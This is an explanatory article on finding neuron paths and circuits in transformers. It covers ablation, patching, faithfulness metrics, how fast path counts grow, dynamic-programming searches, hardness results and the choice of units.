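# Combinatorial explosion of neuron paths in large transformers, and how to prune them

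## Neurons, paths and circuits in a transformer

Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, take in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and score every possible next token. Interpretability research tries to find out which internal parts of a transformer produce a given behaviour, such as choosing a plural verb after a plural noun. One possible answer is a neuron path, a chain of neurons, usually one per layer, along which information travels from the input to the output. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so no method scores them one by one in a large model. Every method instead prunes, meaning that it discards most of the possible paths during the search, and how it prunes affects which path it finds.

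### The residual stream

A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer usually has a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. An attention head copies information from one token's position to another's. An MLP block is a small, ordinary neural network that processes each position separately.

At every position, the model keeps one long vector, called the residual stream, which begins as the token's embedding. Every head and MLP block takes the current vector as input, computes an output and adds it to the vector. The stream is therefore a running sum, and a final matrix turns the total into logits, the scores for the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

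Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the consequence in one line. Count attention layers and MLP blocks separately, and let yⱼ be the output of layer j, fᵢ the function that layer i computes, and y₀ the embedding. Then

yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁)

The formula gives no special weight to the layer directly below. Layer 1's output is still a term of the sum when layer 40 reads it, unless some layer in between writes the negative and cancels it. Elhage and colleagues make the same point by multiplying the output matrix of any layer with the input matrix of any later layer, which is possible because addition is linear. The product, which they call "virtual weights", measures how strongly the later layer picks up what the earlier one wrote. Each unit therefore has a direct connection to all units in later layers, and a path may skip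 any number of layers.

A model does not necessarily use every connection it has. Each head writes to a small part of the stream, and a later head may well read a different part. Most of the work in finding a path is telling the used connections from the unused ones.

Neurons are in the MLP blocks. A block multiplies the residual stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix, the down projection, which brings the result back to the size of the stream. A neuron is one coordinate of the vector after the nonlinearity and before the down projection. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more broadly, for any coordinate of an internal vector, whether or not it follows a nonlinearity. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits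 over neurons in the narrower sense, which there is good reason to prefer. Rotating the residual stream, together with all the matrices that read from or write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so the stream's individual coordinates are arbitrary. Neurons can't be freely rotated in this way, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately.

### A network with four neurons

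Take a network of two layers with two neurons in each, A and B in the first and C and D in the second. It receives "The parents" and has to choose between "are" and "is" as the next word. Attention heads can stay out of the picture, because "parents" is the last word and the information about number already sits where the model makes its prediction. (With "The athlete that the managers like", a head would have to carry the number of "athlete" forward.)

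The input has edges to all four neurons and to the output. A and B each have edges to C, D and the output, but not to each other, because neurons in the same block compute in parallel. C and D each have an edge only to the output, which brings the total to 13 edges.

| Term | Meaning | In the four-neuron network |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Whatever a search treats as one node: a neuron, an attention head, a whole MLP block or a learned feature | A, B, C and D |
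| Edge | A direct connection by which one unit's output enters another unit's input | A → C |
| Candidate graph | All the units and connections that a search may choose from | Input, output, four neurons, 13 edges |
| Path | A chain of connected units from the input to the output | input → A → C → output, one of nine |
| Pattern | A sequence of units that stands for all paths passing through them in order | [input, C, output], which covers three paths: straight to C, by way of A, by way of B |
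| Circuit | A subgraph of the candidate graph that, someone claims, produces a given behaviour | A and C, with the edges input → A, A → C and C → output |

*Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) defines a pattern as a sequence of units in which each neighbouring pair is connected by some path, not necessarily a direct edge. A pattern can start with only an input word and an output, which allows any route between them, and become more specific as one inserts units.

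The researcher chooses the candidate graph. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) points out that a researcher can draw the same computation at different levels of detail by merging or splitting nodes. Another choice is whether to give each token position its own nodes. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two positions as two nodes, so a longer sentence gives a larger graph for the same model.

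### Measuring what a unit does

A search needs a metric, a number to track. For "The parents", the usual metric is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", which is positive when the model prefers the right verb. Marks and colleagues use the difference in log-probabilities, which has the same value because the normalising term cancels. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference, in part because it can also detect units that push against the right answer.

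Ablation tests whether neuron A matters by replacing its activation with another value and measuring the metric again. Types of ablation differ in which value they use. Suppose A's activation is 2.0 on "The parents" and 0.4 on the counterfactual input "The parent", a minimally changed sentence for which the right answer differs. When the model runs on "The parents", zero ablation sets A's activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, which is 1.2 if the dataset consists of these two sentences. Counterfactual ablation sets it to 0.4.

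These replacements remove different things. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) criticizes zero ablation because 0 is an arbitrary value and later units may rely on the average activation as a kind of constant. It also reports that zero ablation gave noisy results. The mean removes what varies across the dataset (here, whether the noun is plural) and keeps what stays the same (that there is a noun at all). *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a counterfactual value has the further advantage of being one the model actually produces on some input.

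The counterfactual method can miss units that matter to the answer, though. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between the two finds the units that deal with which politician it is, but not those that establish that the answer should be a country, because they do the same thing on both sentences. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the counterfactual input largely defines the task, and it does seem hard to say what a unit is important for without naming the other sentence in the comparison.

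Activation patching is the procedure that carries out such a swap:

1. Run the model on "The parent" and store its activations.
2. Run it on "The parents", but overwrite A with the stored 0.4 and let everything after A recompute.
3. Compare the metric with that of the normal run. If it falls from 3 to 1, the effect of A is −2.

One can also patch in the other direction, from "The parents" into "The parent", and see whether the correct plural answer returns. The first direction tests whether a unit is necessary for the behaviour, and the second tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda show how the two tests can disagree, using an invented two-layer circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer turns the combination into "Prize". Patching activations from a run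 on random words into either the head or the neuron breaks the answer, so both look necessary. In the reverse direction, only patching the neuron restores the answer, because its activation from the normal run already includes the effect of the head. Someone who ran only the second experiment would therefore leave the head out of the circuit.

Removing an edge is more selective than ablating a unit. Ablating unit A changes its contribution everywhere. To remove just the edge A → C, Bhaskar and colleagues would replace A's contribution only in the sum that C takes as input, so D and the output would still receive A's normal value.

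### Faithfulness and completeness

Single-unit effects do not say whether a whole circuit accounts for the behaviour. Wang and colleagues formulated three criteria for judging a circuit when they proposed one of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a model of 12 layers with 12 heads each. Faithfulness asks whether the circuit does the task as well as the whole model, completeness whether it contains everything the model uses for the task, and minimality whether it is free of units that are irrelevant to the task. Marks and colleagues express faithfulness and completeness as ratios, and Arora and colleagues use the same ones:

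faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness(C) = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the metric for the full model, m(C) is the metric after ablating everything outside the circuit C, m(M∖C) is the metric after ablating only C, and m(∅) is the metric after ablating every unit. All four are averages over a dataset, so each formula is a ratio of averages. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, with a lower completeness score meaning a more complete circuit.

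Suppose the full four-neuron network scores 3, and with all neurons at their averages it still leans slightly towards "are" and scores 0.5. It scores 2.5 with only A and C intact, and 0.75 with only B and D intact. The circuit of A and C then has a faithfulness of (2.5 − 0.5) / (3 − 0.5) = 0.8 and a completeness of (0.75 − 0.5) / (3 − 0.5) = 0.1. Both formulas subtract 0.5 because otherwise the circuit would get credit for the lean that remains even with every neuron at its average.

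Completeness can reveal parts of the mechanism that faithfulness misses. Suppose B and D form a spare route that stays weak as long as A is active. The circuit of A and C could still be almost perfectly faithful. But if we ablate that circuit, the spare route takes over and the model still answers "are", so completeness is far from 0. This happens in real models. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output only when the heads that normally do it are ablated. They also found heads that push the output away from the right answer. A circuit that leaves out these opposing heads can do better than the full model on the metric, which raises its faithfulness above 1. A faithfulness of 1.2 is not better than 1, because the circuit is missing something that the model does.

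### Why a path and not a list

A list of important neurons would be much easier to get than a path, but it does not give the order of steps. Suppose patching shows that neurons A and C both matter for predicting "are". A might detect the plural, and C might read A and promote the verb. A might instead promote the verb directly, with C reading A only to strengthen the signal. Or the two might read the input independently and never interact. The list is {A, C} in all three cases. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first case mediation and the second amplification, and note that patching one unit at a time does not distinguish them. Patching only the edge from A to the output does, because of these two cases, only amplification has that direct connection.

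Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues state the point in general form. A two-layer network with the output f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x has four paths: one through both layers, one through each layer alone, and one through neither. A researcher may suspect that both layers matter but that f₁ does not use f₀'s output. A set of paths can express this hypothesis by leaving out the path through f₀ and then f₁, but a set of units cannot, because it would include both layers whether or not f₁ uses f₀'s output.

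For example, Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters, answers the question of what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. Their method returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, with names such as "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They interpret these as a sequence from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. Suppressing any one of the six groups except "state" changed the model's top answer.

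This is decent evidence for what the groups do, but weaker evidence for the order in which they act. The "Dallas" neurons lie in layers 0 and 5, the "Texas" neurons in layers 6 and 21, and the "say Austin" neurons in layers 30 and 31, which fits the sequence. But every one of these neurons also has a direct edge to the output, so a "Dallas" neuron in layer 5 could affect the answer without going through the "Texas" neurons. Showing that its effect does go through them requires scoring and testing the edges themselves.

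### Pruning a search and compressing a model

In a path or circuit search, pruning means discarding units, edges or partial paths from the search or the reported result, without changing the model. The word also has an older use in machine learning, and the two kinds of pruning share some techniques. Engineers compress a model by removing heads or layers, which they set to zero, to make it run faster.

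Bhaskar and colleagues borrowed their method for finding circuits from compression, but running the circuits saves no computing time. They freeze all the weights and learn only whether each edge should carry its normal value or a counterfactual value from a second input. To get the counterfactual values, they have to run the full model on the second input as well. The search also needs more memory than ordinary pruning because it keeps the output of every earlier unit separate. In CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters, they found circuits with 0.04% of the edges that matched the full model on a task with Boolean expressions.

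## How many paths there are, and when the number is an obstacle

### Counting the paths

The four-neuron network has nine paths because a path can cross each of its two layers in three ways: through one neuron, through the other, or along the residual stream past both. With d neurons in each of L layers, there are (d + 1)ᴸ paths, or dᴸ if every path must pass through exactly one neuron per layer.

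GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, so it has 3,072¹², or about 7 × 10⁴¹, paths with one neuron per layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers and about 10¹³³ such paths. Allowing paths to skip layers adds less than half a percent to either number. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width, although Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) write in *IPE* that it grows exponentially with both. Adding one layer to GPT-2 small multiplies its paths by about 3,000, roughly as much as doubling the width of all 12 layers (2¹² = 4,096).

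Merging neurons into larger units still leaves too many paths to score one by one. Suppose each attention head and each MLP block of GPT-2 small is a single unit. A path can cross the attention part of a layer in 13 ways (12 heads or a skip) and the MLP part in two, so there are (12 + 1)¹² × 2¹² = 26¹² paths, or about 10¹⁷. Scoring them all at a thousand paths per second would take about three million years. A head also reads the residual stream through three matrices, for its queries, keys and values. If these are treated as three different inputs, there are 74 ways through each layer and about 3 × 10²² paths.

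Token positions multiply the count again, because a path can move to another token whenever it passes through a head. In GPT-2 small, heads carry information only forward in the text. With ten tokens, there are about 2 × 10²² paths from any token to the last position, or 200,000 times the number for a single position. In BERT, an older transformer, heads can carry information in both directions. For sentences of just over ten words, Lu and colleagues count at least 10⁶ paths through BERT when each token has one node per layer, and at least 10¹¹ when the heads are nodes too. Both figures can be reproduced for the small BERT in their grammar experiments, which has six layers of eight heads. Ten choices of token at six points give 10⁶ paths, and eight choices of head in each of six layers multiply that by 8⁶, or about 260,000. The same calculation gives about 10²⁵ paths for the 12-layer model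 with 12 heads per layer that they used for sentiment analysis.

### Edges, subgraphs and small circuits

There are far fewer edges than paths. GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of layers and 3,072² edges between the neurons of each pair, about 6 × 10⁸ in total. Llama 3.1 8B has about 10¹¹. Doubling a model's depth roughly quadruples the number of edges but squares the number of paths. At two bytes per score, a table of all the edges would take up 1.2 gigabytes for GPT-2 small and about 200 gigabytes for Llama, which is a lot but still conceivable.

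The table below leaves out token positions and lets paths skip layers. Its edge counts include those from the input and to the output.

| Candidate graph | Units | Edges | Paths | Possible sets of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-neuron network | 4 | 13 | 9 | 8,192 |
| GPT-2 small, heads and MLP blocks | 156 | 11,611 | 10¹⁷ | a number with 3,500 digits |
| Llama 3.1 8B, heads and MLP blocks | 1,056 | 543,281 | 2 × 10⁵⁸ | 164,000 digits |
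| GPT-2 small, neurons | 36,864 | 6 × 10⁸ | 7 × 10⁴¹ | 188 million digits |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 458,752 | 10¹¹ | 10¹³³ | 31 billion digits |

The last column matters because a search for the best circuit chooses among all possible sets of edges, and *n* edges form 2^*n* possible sets. That number becomes unmanageable even in toy models. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes an attempt to count the circuits that perfectly reproduce a logic gate in small networks trained to compute such gates, each with two inputs and two hidden layers. The search could cover only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the components, so the reported counts are lower bounds.

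A small circuit can also contain a great many paths. Suppose a search has cut GPT-2 small down to five neurons in each of its 12 layers. The remaining 60 neurons have 1,650 edges between them, few enough to list in a spreadsheet, but they form 5¹² paths with one neuron per layer, or about 2.4 × 10⁸. Testing those paths at a thousand per second would take almost three days. Discarding neurons therefore does not by itself identify which path matters, and a report of a circuit this size should list its edges.

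### Adding up all the paths

These path counts are not an obstacle if the score of interest is a sum over all paths, because one can compute the sum without listing its terms. The gradient is such a sum. If each edge's weight is the local derivative of the later unit with respect to the earlier one, and each path's weight is the product of its edge weights, then the derivative of the output with respect to the input is the sum of the weights of all paths between them. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2023) credits this identity to a 1974 paper by Friedrich Bauer.

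Here is a set of weights for the four-neuron network, with rows for where an edge starts and columns for where it ends:

| | A | B | C | D | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| input | 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | | | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | | | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | | | | | 1 |
| D | | | | | −2 |

The nine products range from −4 (by way of A and D) to 8 (by way of B and D), and they add up to 6. Backpropagation gets the same 6 by starting at the output and storing one number per unit, the total over all routes from that unit onwards:

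- C: 1
- D: −2
- A: 1 + 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 1
- B: 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −2
- input: 1 + 2 × 1 + (−2) × (−2) + 1 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 6

This uses each edge once, so the amount of computation is proportional to the number of edges. That saves nothing on a graph with 13 edges and nine paths, but it saves an enormous amount on the graph of GPT-2 small's heads and blocks, which has 11,611 edges and 10¹⁷ paths. For neurons, an ordinary backward pass sends the gradient through the residual stream, which has only 768 coordinates in GPT-2 small, so it doesn't need the 6 × 10⁸ separate edges.

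There is also a matrix form, which gives the totals between all pairs of units at once. Call the table of weights W, with a row and a column for every node and zeros where there is no edge. The entries of W² are the totals over all paths with exactly two edges, those of W³ the totals for three edges, and so on. Paths in a transformer never loop back, so the powers eventually become zero, and

W + W² + W³ + … = (I − W)⁻¹ − I

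where I is the identity matrix. In the example, the entry for input and output is 1 in W, −1 in W² and 6 in W³, which again makes 6. If one replaces every weight by 1, the same formula counts the paths and gives 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. The full matrix does get large: with all of Llama's neurons it would have about 2 × 10¹¹ entries. Some threshold methods use this summed influence to decide which units to discard.

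Elhage and colleagues used the same kind of multiplication, which they called path expansion, on small transformers without MLP blocks. With the attention patterns held fixed, such a model is linear, and each layer passes the stream through unchanged and adds one term per head. Multiplying out two layers of 12 heads gives 13² = 169 terms: one direct route from embedding to output, 24 routes through a single head, and 144 through a head in each layer. MLP blocks make this exact expansion impossible, because a nonlinear function of a sum is not the sum of the function's values. In a full transformer, path products therefore describe how the model responds to small changes around one particular input.

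A sum can also hide strong paths when their signs are opposite. The three paths through A have products of 2, 4 and −4, so A's total is only 2, even though two of the paths are larger than that in magnitude. A researcher who wants to know which path carries the signal needs a different score.

### Finding the strongest path

Finding the path with the largest product takes little more computation than finding the sum over all paths. Du and colleagues point out that backpropagation relies on one algebraic fact, that multiplication distributes over addition. The algorithm still works if we replace addition with another operation that has this property. Using the maximum instead of the sum gives what they call the top gradient path.

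Because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, Du and colleagues store both the most positive and the most negative product at each node, with a pointer to the next node for each. From B to the output, the largest product is 1, by the direct edge or through C, and the smallest is −4, through D. The edge from the input to B has a weight of −2, so the strongest path goes through B and D, with a product of −2 × −4 = 8. A search that stored only the largest product at each node would get −2 × 1 = −2 for B and choose the path through A and C, whose product is 4. Following the pointers recovers the best path exactly, in time proportional to the number of edges. This technique of solving a large problem by storing the answers to its parts is called dynamic programming.

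The method was tested on a six-layer BERT, using 670 sentences in which a noun that differs in number from the subject comes between the subject and the verb. For the subject, the top path mostly followed the skip connections until the last layer, where it went through attention, and 76% of the gradient there passed through the keys. The method was more demanding in practice than the theory might suggest. It needed a custom differentiation library, and computing three such statistics together could take several minutes for one sentence.

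One of these statistics is the entropy of the path products, which measures how evenly the gradient spreads over the paths and is useful to know before reporting a single best path. In the four-neuron example, the strongest path has only 31% of the total absolute weight (8 out of 26), and the entropy is the same as for about seven equally strong paths. Du and colleagues also compute it in linear time. Its meaning for a model's behaviour is less clear. They expected harder tasks to produce higher entropy, but their experiments contradicted this.

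Dynamic programming finds the highest-scoring path for any fixed edge weights, even if those weights are a poor measure of which paths matter. Lu and colleagues used it as a baseline to find the chain of tokens with the largest product of attention weights. When they kept only the nodes on these chains and set the others to zero, BERT's accuracy on choices between two answers dropped to between 47% and 65%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

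### Scores that do not break up into edges

Integrated gradients averages over many points on the integration path, the line from a baseline input to the actual one. Sums over neuron paths are still easy to compute, since one can run a backward pass at each point and average the results. Finding the strongest neuron path is difficult, because every edge has a different weight at each point.

Suppose there are two points, and the edges from the input to A and to B have weight 1 at both. The edge A → C has weight 4 at the first point and 0 at the second, B → C has weight 1 at both, and C → output has weight 0 at the first and 4 at the second. Up to C, the route through A has the higher average, 2 against 1. But over the whole path it averages (4 × 0 + 0 × 4) / 2 = 0, while the route through B averages (1 × 0 + 1 × 4) / 2 = 2. A search that kept only the better route to C would therefore discard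 the better full path.

Averaging each edge separately and then multiplying the averages would make dynamic programming valid again, but it gives a different score. In this example, the route through A scores 4 even though it carries nothing at either point.

Du and colleagues present their algorithm as a way to avoid the exponential computation that earlier path searches required. One of these searches, by Lu and others in 2020, listed and ranked 40,000 paths in a two-layer LSTM, a type of network that predates transformers. The algorithm works for the gradient at a single input, but Lu and colleagues' later search on BERT averages products over some 50 points. They used a greedy search there, noting in an appendix that dynamic programming would be possible for simple gradients but not for integrated ones. They give the reason in a sentence rather than a proof, but the two-point example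 suggests they are right about the standard procedure.

Interventions are harder still. Brunello and colleagues measure a path by removing its contribution and nothing else. For a path through units a and b, they subtract a's output from what b receives, recompute b, and pass on only the change:

Δₐ = −fₐ(xₐ)

Δ_b = f_b(x_b + Δₐ) − f_b(x_b)

Here x is what a unit normally receives and f is the function it computes. The change then goes to the next unit, and so on up to the logits. No edge has a fixed weight in this procedure. For example, suppose b outputs its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise, and that it normally receives 1. Removing a contribution of 0.5 lowers b's output by 0.5, but removing a contribution of 3 lowers it by only 1.

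Since they can't test every path, Brunello and colleagues work backwards from the logits and extend a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. They assume that a complete path contributes at most as much as the partial path it extends. This can fail when contributions cancel. If the weights in the table above define a linear network with an input of 1, neuron D has the value −1 and adds 2 to the output, so a search with a threshold of 3 would discard it. Yet the strongest path, which contributes 8, goes through D. D has a small effect only because the contribution it receives from B mostly cancels those from A and the input.

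Brunello and colleagues' results are consistent with the number of paths being a practical obstacle. They tested circuits on a task in which the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. The benchmark score measures the distance between circuit and model, and 0 is best. Their search scored 0.02 on GPT-2 small. On the deeper Qwen-2.5 it scored 0.57, not much better than the 0.72 of random edges, while a method that scores single edges with integrated gradients scored 0.01. They suspect that their search found too few edges for a model of that size, and suggest lowering the threshold or allowing more candidates. They did not test this, so the comparison doesn't show that path scores are inherently worse.

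The number of paths is the greatest obstacle when neurons are ablated together. Where a model has spare units, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small, scores for single neurons do not predict the effect of ablating several at once. In a model with L layers of d neurons each, an exhaustive search for the set of one neuron per layer with the largest joint effect would need dᴸ runs, one for each combination.

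### Long paths and short paths

The strongest paths might all be short. If so, the enormous number of paths would matter less. The first evidence for this came from image classifiers. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) studied residual networks, whose blocks add their output to a running sum as transformer layers do. They "unravelled" a network of n blocks into 2ⁿ paths, one for each choice of which blocks to enter and which to skip. *On residual network depth* (2025) takes up this view.

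Veit and colleagues' main example had 54 blocks and so about 2 × 10¹⁶ paths. Path lengths follow a binomial distribution, and more than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 blocks. To see which lengths matter, they ran the whole network forwards, then sent the gradient back through k randomly chosen blocks and only the skip connections of the rest. They repeated this 1,000 times for each k. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with path length. They multiplied the gradient at each length by the number of paths of that length, and concluded that almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

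In a further experiment, only 23 randomly chosen blocks were active at each training step, so the network learned mostly from short paths. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Even so, 0.45% of 2 × 10¹⁶ is about 8 × 10¹³ paths. The calculation also ignores cancellation between paths, because it multiplies average gradient sizes by path counts. It concerns the gradient that trains an image classifier, and a language model might well use a few long paths for a particular behaviour.

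Two results hint that strong paths are short in transformers too. On the paths that Lu and colleagues found in BERT, about three quarters of the attention-head and skip-connection nodes were skip connections. The top paths that Du and colleagues found also had long stretches of skip connections. Neither result shows how many MLP neurons a strong path needs, because neither group treated neurons as separate steps.

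Limiting the length of neuron paths would greatly reduce their number. GPT-2 small has 7 × 10⁴¹ paths in total, but only 6 × 10⁸ pass through exactly two neurons and about 6 × 10¹² through exactly three. More than 99% of the paths pass through a neuron in every layer, because there are so many neurons to choose from. A search for one neuron per layer covers only these longest paths, and there is little evidence that they matter most.

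### What the hardness results say

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, give strong reasons to doubt that a cleverer algorithm could find the best circuit without trying all the subsets. They study MLPs with single neurons as units. In one problem, you are given a network, an input and a number u, and must find at most u neurons that produce the network's output on that input by themselves. They prove that this is NP-complete, which means that a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for many other problems for which none is known. Finding a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output is also NP-complete, and so is finding a small set to patch.

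Finding a circuit that agrees with the network on every possible input is harder still, since even checking a single candidate may require a search through the inputs. Adolfi and colleagues also show that the problem stays hard when the network is shallow, when the circuit is small, and when the solution only has to be approximate, under the standard notions of approximation. A shallow network has comparatively few paths, so the difficulty comes from how neurons combine, and a method that avoided listing paths would still face it.

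These results concern the worst case. No efficient algorithm is likely to succeed on every network, but trained networks may have some structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues mention this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. Their circuits also have to match the network's output exactly, whereas researchers usually accept a faithfulness of, say, 0.9. Adolfi and colleagues expect the results to carry over to neuron-level searches in transformers, because transformers contain MLPs.

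Some weaker questions can be answered quickly. One is how to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it, though the others may be superfluous. The full network reproduces the behaviour and the empty one doesn't, so if neurons are removed in a fixed order, some removal must break it. The circuit just before that removal is quasi-minimal, and binary search can find it in about 16 tests for GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues (2023) that removes one component at a time if the behaviour hardly changes, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones. This would explain why its circuits can be useful and still contain parts that do nothing.

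Researchers can also test whether a behaviour survives the removal of any subset of a small set of neurons. The number of tests grows exponentially only with the size of that set, so ten suspected spare neurons require at most 1,024 tests.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines levels of minimality between quasi-minimal and smallest. One is local minimality, where removing any single component breaks the circuit. Repeated passes over all the components are guaranteed to find a locally minimal circuit, but the number of tests grows with the square of the number of components. That could mean a billion tests for GPT-2 small's neurons and over a hundred million for its 11,611 edges between heads and blocks. The paper's experiments are on vision models.

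Even a locally minimal circuit can be larger than necessary. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components whose outputs the network combines by XOR, an operation under which two equal values cancel. The result is always x₂. The first component outputs x₂, and the second and third both output x₁. A circuit of these three is correct, and removing any one of them makes it wrong. But the second and third cancel each other, so removing both leaves a correct circuit with only the first component. A search that tests one removal at a time would miss this smaller circuit.

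## Choosing the units and cutting the graph before the search

A search can find only paths in its candidate graph, so choosing that graph is the first pruning decision and often the largest. Using attention heads and MLP blocks as units, rather than neurons, reduces the number of edges in GPT-2 small from 6 × 10⁸ to 11,611.

### Neurons, heads, blocks and features

These are the main options in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B:

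| Unit | Number per layer | What the choice hides |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | 1 | Which neurons in the block matter |
| Attention head | 32 | Which part of the information the head copies |
| Coordinate of the MLP output | 4,096 | Which neurons wrote to it |
| Neuron | 14,336 | Concepts that are spread over many neurons |
| Feature of a sparse autoencoder | 32,768 | Whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct |

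Large units reduce the computation a search needs, but they merge paths that carry different information. Suppose one neuron in a block passes on the fact that "parents" is plural, and another passes on the fact that it refers to people. A search over blocks would report a single path for both.

An MLP block can be split into neurons, before the down projection, or into output coordinates, after it. Arora and colleagues compared the two on Llama 3.1 8B, using four types of sentence that test subject-verb agreement. For each type, they scored all units on 300 pairs of sentences, using integrated gradients with ten steps. They kept the *k* highest-scoring units, set the rest to their averages, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 other pairs. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of output coordinates, even though each layer has 3.5 times as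 many neurons as output coordinates.

Their explanation is that the nonlinearity makes neurons a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture encourages features to line up with individual neurons, whereas the output coordinates are not privileged in this way. A neuron with an activation of 2 adds twice its column of the down projection to the residual stream, and that column usually has nonzero entries in most of the 4,096 coordinates. A circuit of output coordinates may therefore need many coordinates to preserve one neuron's contribution.

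Arora and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and their score statistics fit it. The neuron scores had more outliers than the output-coordinate scores, so a few neurons accounted for more of the effect. The top-scoring neurons were also spread over the depth of the model, while the top-scoring output coordinates were mostly in the last two layers, so a path search over output coordinates would find few early steps. Arora and colleagues found a similar factor of 100 in Gemma 2 2B, but on the same grammar benchmark.

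These circuits contain only MLP units, and ablation affects only units in the candidate graph, so the attention heads keep running in every test. A faithfulness near 1 does not mean that the neurons could do the task without the attention heads.

Learned features are meant for the case where a neuron responds to several unrelated things or a concept is spread over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns an activation vector x into feature values

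f = g(W(x − b) + c)

where W, b and c are learned and g leaves only a few values above zero. A decoder then rebuilds x from those few. A transcoder uses similar features but learns to imitate what an MLP block does to its input. This helps a path search, because an edge can run from one feature to another without passing through the block's nonlinearity.

The drawback of an SAE is its error term. If the activation is (2.0, 1.0) and the decoder returns (1.8, 1.1), the remaining (0.2, −0.1) belongs to no feature. Dropping this remainder changes the model under study, but keeping it adds a node that nobody can interpret and leaves a gap in the explanation of any path through that node. Arora and colleagues, following Marks and colleagues, included error terms in their SAE circuits whenever the scores were high enough.

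It is not clear that features are worth this extra effort. When Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients, SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller than neuron circuits. The gap closed when they switched to RelP, an attribution method that needs one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a more mixed result. It uses a replacement score, which is the share of path weight from input to output that avoids error terms. The full set of neurons scores 1 because it leaves nothing out. In the practical range of 10 to 100 active units, Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than a reduced set of neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

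Researchers sometimes narrow the pool further by hand or by using descriptions of the neurons. Arora and colleagues excluded 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many positions, because these neurons did not seem specific to any task. To trace expressions of distress in Gemma 3 27B, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* used a language model, Claude Haiku, to keep only neurons related to apology or distress. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it can't show that the behaviour runs mainly through such neurons, because the filter removed all the others.

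### Token positions

Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two positions as two units, but a search can also merge them. Merging divides the number of neuron nodes by the length of the prompt and makes it possible to average over prompts of different lengths.

Merging a neuron's positions into one unit hides where in the prompt the neuron acts. For "The secretaries near the cars", Arora and colleagues found mostly middle-layer neurons for the noun's grammatical number at "secretaries" and "near", and very late neurons for the verb's number at "cars", where the model makes its prediction. One neuron in layer 19 scored 0.151 at "secretaries", 0.037 at "near" and 0.091 at "cars". Merging would turn these into a single score of 0.279, and the circuit would no longer show grammatical number moving from the subject to the end of the prompt. The problem is worse when scores have opposite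 signs, because they cancel. A neuron that scores 0.2 at one position and −0.2 at another gets a total of 0, so a search would discard it.

How much this matters in practice is uncertain. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) scores every edge separately at every position in five models. The cosine similarity between the scores for different groups of inputs was 0.949 to 0.982 with positions kept apart, and 0.948 to 0.987 after summing over positions. These ranges are nearly the same, but signed scores can cancel in the sum, so the comparison can't separate a change in which edges the model uses from a change in where it uses them.

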